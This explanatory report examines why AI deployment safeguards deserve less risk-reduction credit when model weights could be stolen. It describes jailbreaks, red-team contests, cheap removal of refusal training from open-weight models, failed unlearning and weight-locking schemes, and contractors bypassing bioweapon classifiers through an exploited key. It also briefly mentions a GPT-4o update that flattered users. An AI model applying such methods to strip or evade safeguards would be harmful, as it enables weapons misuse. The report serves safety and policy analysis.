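# Model weight security as a condition for crediting AI deployment safeguards

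## What are deployment safeguards, and what does it mean to credit them?

Deployment safeguards are the measures an AI developer uses to limit what people can get from a model that it hosts. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that block certain answers, and checks on who may use the model. Several developers now sell access to models that, by their own testing, might help someone build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems, and they justify this by citing these safeguards. But someone who steals a copy of the model can run it without the developer's filters or access checks. How much the safeguards reduce risk therefore depends partly on how well the developer protects the model from theft.

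### Weights, models and hosted products

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these repeatedly until the model gives good answers, and they contain whatever the model has learned, including anything dangerous. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and warns that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

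To run a model, a person needs the weights, software that performs the right arithmetic with them, and enough suitable hardware. They do not need the training data or the huge computing clusters used for training. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that customising a model from its published weights usually takes far less skill and computing power than training a new one.

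Most people use AI models through a product and never handle the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, meaning the trained network with its weights, from the system that a company builds around it, which includes components such as a user interface and safety filters. A hosted product is a system running on servers that the developer controls. The user's prompt travels to the server, the server runs the model, and text comes back, while the weights stay on the server. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, points out that this arrangement lets a developer add content filters and control every point of access. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone may download, gives up that control.

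Anthropic sells two products that show the distinction clearly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, which relaxes some of them. When Anthropic tested the June 2026 versions on hacking tasks, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still had the hacking skill in its weights, but it scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards recognised the tasks and passed them to the older model.

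### Where each safeguard sits

Refusal training is the one safeguard that the weights contain. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, so the tendency to refuse becomes part of the same numbers that hold its knowledge. Developers usually keep a "helpful-only" version without this training to test what the model could do if it did not refuse. Refusal is a weak barrier on its own. Anthropic acknowledged in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that many publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording or structuring a prompt to make safeguards fail) got around the refusals of most models at the time.

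That weakness is the main reason for adding classifiers. A classifier is a separate AI model that runs on the developer's servers and looks for harmful content. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up with two classifiers. One screens every request before the main model sees it, and the other reads the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. Most products block what the classifiers catch, but Fable 5 handed such requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

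Classifiers are separate from the main model, so a developer can tighten or loosen them without retraining it. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with blocks on most biology and chemistry requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too much harmless work, though it still barred dual-use areas such as virology and toxicology.

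Monitoring also happens on the servers, but after the model has answered. No user is waiting for an offline classifier's result, so it can be larger and slower than the classifiers that block answers in real time, and it can catch jailbreaks that they missed. This requires records of past traffic, and since June 2026 Anthropic has kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

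Some safeguards are rules for accounts, such as access controls and bans. A developer may check a customer's identity, or vet an organisation by hand before switching off some classifiers for it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. They pair bans with identity checks because a ban does little if the user can open a new account in five minutes.

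These safeguards need upkeep because people keep finding new jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any question in a dangerous field. It also paid outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys. Once it had an example of a new attack, it could train an updated classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in an hour or two, but deploying it sometimes took days.

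Developers stack these measures because none of them is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach defence in depth. If a request gets past one layer, another layer with different weaknesses will probably stop it. That reasoning works only for requests that have to pass through all the layers.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger protections. A model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a comparable scale. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches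 the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

The case for releasing a model below a capability threshold is simple, because the model lacks the dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case. Above the threshold, that argument no longer holds, and the developer has to show that its mitigations keep the ability from people who would misuse it.

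In practice, developers often make the switch before they are sure. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone create biological weapons. By contrast, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the protections, and then judged that these sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

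### Safeguard credit

Safeguard credit is the reduction in risk that a developer or reviewer attributes to safeguards in the last step of that judgment, when deciding whether a model may be released. Developers mostly argue for this credit in words, but Clymer and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, show how it could be calculated.

They consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who try to cause large-scale harm with a model's help. For any situation A, the expected damage per year is

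R(A) = a · D · ∫ p_A(t) f_T(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The function f_T(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p_A(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The developer calculates R for three cases: with no AI model available, with the model stripped of safeguards, and with the safeguarded product. The release adds a risk of R(safeguarded) − R(none), which the developer compares with the most it will accept. The safeguard credit is R(unsafeguarded) − R(safeguarded).

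In the calculation, safeguards reduce risk by adding time to a dangerous project. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a project needs 60 dangerous answers and that a novice can make use of three a day. With an unsafeguarded model, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success only on day 60, and by then many will have given up. Clymer and colleagues write the extra time needed to get r answers as E(r). All the credit for the safeguards comes from E(r), so if E(r) falls to zero, the safeguarded product is as dangerous as the unsafeguarded model.

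To estimate E(r), a developer pays a red team, a group that attacks the safeguards and records how long it needs. Anthropic ran a public contest of this kind on an early set of classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Anthropic later deployed different, smaller classifiers, so the figure is only a rough guide.

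Anthropic has also measured the credit more directly. In a 2025 trial, it asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no experience in biology to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a jailbreak that an expert had written for them. The group with the unsafeguarded model wrote significantly better plans than either of the others. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, even though it had an extra day. With eight people in each group, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as ineffective. The difference in plan quality between the two groups that had a model is close to what safeguard credit means.

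The decision to release Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 shows how a developer uses this credit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers tests of the model without Fable's extra safeguards. Some tests used an earlier helpful-only version, since refusals would have hidden part of what the model could do. The model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions involving images, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. It also passed the mark that Anthropic treats as notable on two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and treated it as though it had.

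The company then released the model to the public. It listed its protections, including real-time classifiers, access controls and rapid responses to jailbreaks, and concluded that they made the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". So the company accepted that the weights might well hold enough knowledge to help a novice towards a weapon, but argued that Fable's users would not be able to access it.

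### The hidden premise

Nearly all the evidence in such an argument concerns people who use the product. The red team attacks the product, and E(r) measures the hours that a customer would lose to its classifiers and bans. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak appears and the risk takes three months to rise past the acceptable level, which gives the developer time to repair the safeguards or, if that fails, to restrict access to the model. Even this last resort works only if the developer hosts the model. The whole argument rests on the premise that everyone who reaches the model does so through the product. It therefore doesn't cover someone with a copy of the weights, who can run the model without an account or the developer's server.

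The last main claim in Clymer and colleagues' example is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is deployed. They support it partly with a single judgment, that no actor outside the developer "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". This is weak support compared with the red-teaming and simulation behind the other claims, and it leaves out the developer's own staff. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which recommend how developers should test safeguards, explicitly exclude security against model theft. That is sensible, because people who are good at jailbreaking chatbots may not be good at auditing a data centre. But a developer could follow the guidance fully and still end up with a risk estimate that holds only if someone else has dealt with theft.

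Anthropic has been more explicit. Its 2025 report on safeguards lists theft of the weights among the ways an attacker might get sustained help from the model, and the 2026 system card counts security against theft among the protections that keep the risk low. The 2025 report considers two cases. The would-be weapon-maker might steal the weights, which Anthropic thought would be very challenging for the vast majority of attackers. Or the weapon-maker might use a version without safeguards that somebody else had stolen and made widely available. Anthropic considered this unlikely too, since the thief would have to spread the model without the company noticing and shutting it down.

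The second case matters more for the novices in these risk estimates. A person with $30,000 and no expertise is not going to break into a leading AI company, but could use a leaked copy of the weights if a criminal group or a government had already stolen them. The premise can therefore fail because of people who are not in the developer's model of misuse, and red-teaming the product cannot show how likely that is. Whether the premise holds depends on weight security, the measures that prevent the theft, leaking or unauthorised copying of weights.

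## What is left of each safeguard once the weights are stolen?

Most safeguards work only on traffic that passes through the developer's servers, so they have no effect on a stolen copy running elsewhere. Refusal training and a few rarer protections are part of the weights. A thief has to remove or bypass these, and researchers have measured how hard that is.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

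A classifier can block an answer only because the developer's software sends the answer to it first and waits for the result. The model runs just as well without that step. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that when developers publish filters alongside an open-weight model, anyone with the model can trivially switch them off. Someone who steals only a hosted model has no filters to switch off, because the classifiers are separate programs. A thief who copied those too could run the model without them.

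This matters most where classifiers provide most of the protection. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5, for example, would have had roughly the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

Monitoring depends on records of use, and a stolen copy sends none to the developer. Anthropic's 30-day store of traffic, for example, would contain nothing from the thief's machines. The developer could not see which jailbreaks people were using on the copy or identify suspicious users to warn or report.

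Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given time. A thief with a stolen copy is limited only by their own hardware, which makes jailbreaks easier to find. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The provider of a hosted product would have a record of those attempts and may close the account, whereas someone with a private copy can make ten thousand attempts unnoticed. A thief could therefore get past the refusal training more easily than a customer could, even without altering it.

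Identity checks and bans apply to accounts, which neither the thief nor anyone who receives the model from the thief needs.

Later repairs don't reach the copy either. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later that year. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall those copies. Similarly, a developer can retrain a classifier in under an hour or shut down the whole product, but a stolen copy will keep working as it did on the day of the theft.

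### Removing refusal training

A freshly stolen copy would still refuse many of the requests that the hosted model refuses, because the effects of refusal training are stored in the weights. But refusals are easy to remove, because refusal training mostly changes whether the model will answer and leaves its knowledge in place. The model picks up most of that knowledge earlier, in pretraining, a much longer stage in which it learns from an enormous collection of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes the effect of such late training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, either by training the model further or by editing the weights directly, a practice called abliteration.

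Nobody has published an experiment on stolen weights. Open-weight models are the closest public substitute, because a person who downloads one has all of the weights and no supervision, as a thief would.

The first results date from 2023, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several of them. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. In another, about a hundred training examples were enough to undo safety training. Adam Hadley, who runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that removing the safety training from a model of that size, also for under $200, left it refusing only about 1% of requests.

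Those models are now old. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones much more systematically. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), searching through 40 settings for each. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer. To rule out tampering that simply broke the model, they accepted a result only if the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth.

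All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Hossain and colleagues made fewer attempts on two larger models, which resisted no better. Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. A high score means that an answer looks useful, but it might not work in a laboratory.

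When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition about ability and looked only for the most compliant version, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Removing refusals carelessly can therefore ruin a model. But for every model they tried, at least one way of removing most of the refusals preserved most of the ability.

OpenAI has published the most thorough test on a larger model. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expertise and perhaps several million dollars of computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. Further training reduced its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests, such as one of graduate-level science questions,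 held steady. On one of their biology tests, which covers the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than human experts.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the altered model specifically in biology and hacking. It improved on many of the biology tests, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own four, by one point. OpenAI had placed o3, an older hosted model, below its High threshold. The extra hacking training made little difference, and the original model had never refused the hacking tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model fell short of High in both fields.

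This result helped persuade OpenAI to release the weights. In its worst case, the company gave its refusal training no credit and relied on the model being too weak to cause severe harm even if it answered every request. A developer whose model is already above the threshold can't make this argument about theft, because the stolen model would already have the dangerous ability.

People have also removed the safeguards from much larger models. Hadley cites a July 2026 experiment on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and says that other large models have had their safeguards removed within days of release. His organisation asked 27 models for help with terrorism, and 57% of the answers were full refusals. Two of the 27 were models that third parties had posted on public download sites with the safeguards removed, and these complied with 89%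 and 100% of the requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight models that people have modified specifically to disable their safeguards.

The evidence is thinner for the largest models. Hadley warns that abliteration gets harder as models grow, and that at the largest scale it is uncertain and often makes the model worse. When he wrote, nobody had shown publicly whether the newest large models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, would resist it. Hossain and colleagues found no extra resistance in their two larger models, but Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the bigger of the two.

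There is also some evidence from closed models. For comparison with gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals out of o4-mini and used a helpful-only version of o3. A thief might be able to skip this training by stealing a helpful-only version, which has no refusals to remove.

Refusals can even weaken unintentionally. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers chat models given extra training on harmless material. Training on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs across seven models, and compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points. Training on narrower tasks mostly had little effect. Refusals also held up better in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, than in the other models. A thief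 who adapted a stolen model to an ordinary purpose might therefore weaken its refusals without meaning to, but could not count on it.

### Filtering the training data

If refusals fail because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, a developer could try to keep it out through data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training text before training. Of the protections that would be stolen along with the weights, data filtering has held up best in tests.

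O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full set of documents and others on sets that left out documents on the riskier parts of biology. The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions related to biological threats, where they did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side.

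O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) on the subject. The training ran for 10,000 steps and took around 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The models largely resisted it, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

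The filtering did fail when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, because the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of later training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, stopped them from doing so. But when the researchers trained the models further and also supplied the passage, every model they tested failed, including those with both defences.

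How much this weakness matters depends on who has the copy. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model has to look up a dangerous fact, its user could often have looked it up too, so the model adds little. They also admit that 10,000 steps is not much, because an attacker who can manage a hundred can manage thousands more for little money. They think finding good training material would be harder. The harmless stand-in data and tests they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data would require rarer expertise. That is a serious obstacle for a novice with a leaked copy, but probably a much smaller one for a government that already employs weapons scientists and has its own documents.

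It is also unclear how well the method would work on the models that people would most want to steal. The filtered models were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The tests used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can't easily be sure they have removed every harmful document from training sets as large as those used for leading models. Hacking is especially awkward to filter because skill at writing code is commercially valuable and also helps attackers.

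OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several biology-related collections roughly in half. It then compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained without the same cut. The two did about equally well on general tests, so if the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial gap. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can presumably learn a subject from half of the documents about it. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on the details of how it is done.

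Those details are mostly secret. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. Public test results are a better guide. Claude Fable 5.1 scored more than twice as high as human experts on virology questions, so whatever filtering Anthropic did left a great deal of virology in the weights.

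O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could also use filtering in hosted products. A developer could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could access only when serving trusted users. Someone who stole only the weights would not get that knowledge. The developer would also have to protect the database, but that might be easier because the servers for ordinary customers would never need a copy.

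### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Data filtering has to happen before pretraining, and a developer may not want to retrain an expensive model from scratch. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep later changes to the model from restoring that knowledge or the model's compliance with harmful requests.

Neither unlearning nor tamper-resistant methods have lasted long under attack. According to Casper and colleagues, dozens of steps of further training have consistently undone the best unlearning methods. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but independent testers have found that even the best methods last only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that developers prepare a model for a narrow class of attacks,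 while testers can choose others. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Hossain and colleagues included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct among their 21 models, all published by the defences' inventors. The most effective defence, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, from 0.88 for the undefended model. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A company could hardly sell a model that damaged, and a thief would still get harmful answers from it.

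Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models. Two of the defences lowered the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, yet the models still gave harmful answers after tampering. Others lowered knowledge scores less but gave almost no protection. The team then weakened the attack and tuned two defences against it. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82. Thieves with a copy of the weights have no reason to limit themselves to weak attacks, and they can keep a spare copy in case an attack goes wrong.

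There is little sign that frontier developers rely on these methods. Wallace and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, say that future open releases will probably need ways to stop users from training a model towards certain tasks. Hadley writes that no developer of open-weight models has publicly and convincingly shown a way to build in refusals that people can't remove. He also knew of no major open release whose developer had tried to remove the model's safeguards and published the result, though gpt-oss seems to be an exception. A developer of a hosted model could privately run the same experiment on its own weights, and the results would be the obvious evidence to offer if it wanted credit for tamper resistance after theft.

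### Locking or encrypting the weights

Developers can encrypt stored weights, which helps if a thief gets the files but not the key. Encryption is part of weight security, and it stops protecting a copy once somebody decrypts it. Some researchers want to go further and make weights that other people can hold, and perhaps even run, without being able to do whatever they like with them.

One such scheme, TaylorMLP, converts part of a model into a different mathematical form, which users can run at a reduced speed but are not supposed to be able to turn back into the original weights. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights in each of six models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each recovery took no more than ten minutes and cost no more than 22 cents. TaylorMLP's inventors had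 offered only informal reasons for thinking that the conversion was hard to reverse.

Homomorphic encryption has a much firmer basis. It lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so in principle someone could run an encrypted model without ever seeing its weights. But it is extremely slow. Casper and colleagues report that current tools can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K2 has more than ten thousand times as many.

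Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. If it worked reliably, stolen weights would be useless on any other machine. Casper and colleagues expect it to help only in niche cases, because it needs specialised equipment that many developers and users don't have. But they are discussing open-weight models, and a company that runs its model only in its own data centres might find hardware locking easier. Another option is to give out most of a model and keep the rest on a server. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, though, and nobody knows how the difficulty grows with model size.

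No frontier developer is publicly known to use any of these schemes to make a stolen model useless.

### What still limits a thief

A thief who has dealt with the safeguards still has to run the model, and the best models are very large. Developers of the closed models that a thief would be after seldom publish their sizes, so this estimate uses Kimi K3 as a stand-in. Its download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. To run at a useful speed, the weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 needs at least 12 of them to hold its weights. In practice that would mean two servers with eight chips each, which would cost about $1,150 a day at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The novice with $30,000 in the misuse calculation could rent them for nearly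 four weeks.

These costs rule out a hobbyist with a home computer, but not a company, a well-funded criminal group or a government. Only one of them has to pay for others to get access. Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with the means could run a stripped model as an online service from a permissive country and sell accounts. The thief could also distill the stolen model by training a smaller one on its answers. The smaller model would be less capable but could run on much cheaper machines.

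The thief also needs software that can run the model. This is easy to find for open-weight models. NVIDIA, for example, lists three public programs that can run Kimi K2.5. A closed model may have an unusual design that public programs can't handle. A thief who took only the weights would then have to work out the design and write new software, which could take skilled engineers some time. It would take much less time if the thief had also copied the developer's code, and someone who got far enough into a company's network to take the weights may well have been able to copy the code too.

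A lack of expertise limits some uses of stolen weights more than others. Wallace and colleagues note that preparing some of their biology training data took more skill than a novice is likely to have. Removing refusals takes less skill, and one competent person can do it for everybody. Hadley found that stripped open-weight models circulate on the same public sites as the originals and are just as easy to download. A thief would also have to rebuild the tools that come with a hosted product. In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, but a browser is not hard to add.

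Finally, a stolen model doesn't improve unless the thief trains it, while the developer keeps releasing stronger ones. Age should matter a good deal in hacking, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the weaknesses that an old model can exploit. It matters less in biology, because a method for making a pathogen still works after a better model comes out. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the thief's advantage over people who download an open model may not last long.

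### Do the safeguards count for nothing?

It is tempting to say that safeguards count for nothing once somebody has stolen the weights. For the safeguards on the server, this is exactly true of anyone who has a copy. For refusal training it is nearly true, and the calculation by Clymer and colleagues helps to show why. They measure safeguards by E(r), the extra time that a user needs to get r dangerous answers. On a hosted product E(r) grows with r, because each new request has to get past the classifiers and risks another ban. A thief has to remove the refusals only once. If that takes a time c, then for the thief

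E(r) = c

however many answers the thief wants. Someone who receives the stripped model from the thief does not even have to spend c. The safeguard still costs something, but the cost no longer grows with the amount of harm that a person is trying to do. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, it came to less than $200.

Filtering the training data can leave a thief with a less capable model, but the developer can't count this as a separate safeguard. The helpful-only version that it tests already lacks whatever the filtering removed, so the capability result includes the benefit. The same goes for any unlearning the developer did before the tests, but in that case the helpful-only result may be too low, because a thief could restore some of the knowledge.

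The safeguards work as well as they did before the theft for everyone who does not have a copy of the weights, which most customers will never have. A jailbreaker on the hosted product still faces the classifiers, monitoring and bans. If the thief keeps the model private, one dangerous person or organisation can use it without the safeguards. If the thief publishes it, so can anyone who can afford the hardware or finds a service that runs the model for them.

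## How much credit can safeguards carry while theft remains possible?

How much credit safeguards deserve depends on how likely the weights are to be stolen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that if a model could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue strongly that these people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A single risk estimate therefore has to cover both the hosted product and a stolen copy.

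### The two-route model

The open-access harm is the extra harm that would result if anyone could use the model without safeguards. Let s be the share of that harm the safeguards prevent when people can reach the model only through the product. Let q be the chance that the relevant adversary (whoever the developer fears will misuse the model) obtains stolen weights and can run them.

If the adversary has no stolen copy, the safeguards prevent s. If the adversary has one, they prevent roughly nothing. The reduction that a developer can credit is therefore

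(1 − q) · s + q · 0 = s(1 − q)

and the share of the open-access harm that remains is 1 − s(1 − q). The safeguard credit that Clymer and colleagues calculate assumes that nobody has stolen the model, and allowing for theft multiplies it by (1 − q).

Nobody knows the true values, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the safeguards stop 95% of the harm and the adversary has a 4% chance of obtaining the weights in a year. The credit is 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912, which leaves 8.8% of the harm. The table shows how much remains with better safeguards and over a longer period.

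| Share of harm that safeguards stop (s) | Theft impossible | 4% chance of theft | After five years at 4% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 22.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 19.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

If theft were impossible, raising safeguard effectiveness (s) from 95% to 99% would cut the remaining harm by four-fifths. With a 4% chance of theft (q), the same improvement cuts it by less than half, and even perfect safeguards leave 4% of the harm expected without them. The better the safeguards are, the lower q has to be before stolen weights stop causing more of the remaining harm than the product does. That threshold is about 4.8% with s at 95% and about 1% with s at 99%.

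The figures in the last column are high because a developer cannot recall leaked weights. If the chance of theft is 4% each year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Jailbreaks do not accumulate in this way. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, partly because it could repair each one. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company knew of no such public jailbreak in at least the previous six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones it found privately.

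### Whose chance of theft?

The value of q varies widely between adversaries, which a single figure obscures. A novice has almost no chance of stealing the weights directly, but an intelligence service may have a good one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protecting weights against top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its February report. It says its protections should stop most attackers, but it excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and sophisticated insiders. This supports a low q for an ordinary criminal gang, but not for any of the excluded groups.

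For a novice, q has to account for copies that a thief passes on, so it is at least the probability that someone steals the weights times the probability that the copy then spreads to people like the novice.

To allow for several groups of adversaries, a developer can weight each group by its share w of the open-access harm:

credit = Σ wᵢ sᵢ (1 − qᵢ)

Suppose, again for illustration, that safeguards stop 95% of the harm from novices and state-backed teams alike, and that novices have a 2% chance of obtaining stolen weights while the teams have a 30% chance. The credit is about 90% if novices would cause nine-tenths of the open-access harm, but 69% if the state-backed teams would, even though the classifiers and security are the same. This may be why Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that could help novices make known weapons, but much stronger security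 for models that could help expert teams create new ones.

There is little evidence for estimating any of these chances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, partly because a competent thief would try to hide the theft. Also, if five developers had each held valuable weights for four years, and each had faced a 14% chance of theft every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no theft at all.

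The model makes several other simplifications. It treats theft as all or nothing, although a thief who keeps the copy private adds only that thief's share of the harm. It assumes the stolen AI model's danger stays constant, which is more realistic for biology than for hacking. The five-year figures also assume that security stays the same. Finally, the model works with averages, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can count the same as a certain but much smaller loss.

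It also assumes that everyone who uses the hosted model faces the safeguards, which is not always true. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights. The chats in the headline came from a separate failure, in which about 50,000 contractors used models without those classifiers for nearly a year, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Harm from such access belongs in s because the safeguards fail to stop it, but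 a red team that attacks only the public product will not find this kind of access.

### A gate or a discount

If weight security is a precondition for crediting safeguards, it could work as a gate or as a discount. A gate would give safeguards no credit until security reaches a set level. A discount would apply at every security level and reduce their credit as theft becomes more likely. The discounted credit would be s(1 − q), where s is the credit safeguards would get if theft were impossible and q is the probability of theft.

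Anthropic has used something like both approaches. Under the version of its policy in force in May 2025, it assessed whether its safeguards could withstand persistent misuse and whether its weights were highly protected against non-state thieves, and it would deploy once it had met both standards. In the 2026 version, it recommends a single argument covering both misuse and theft, which is closer to a discount.

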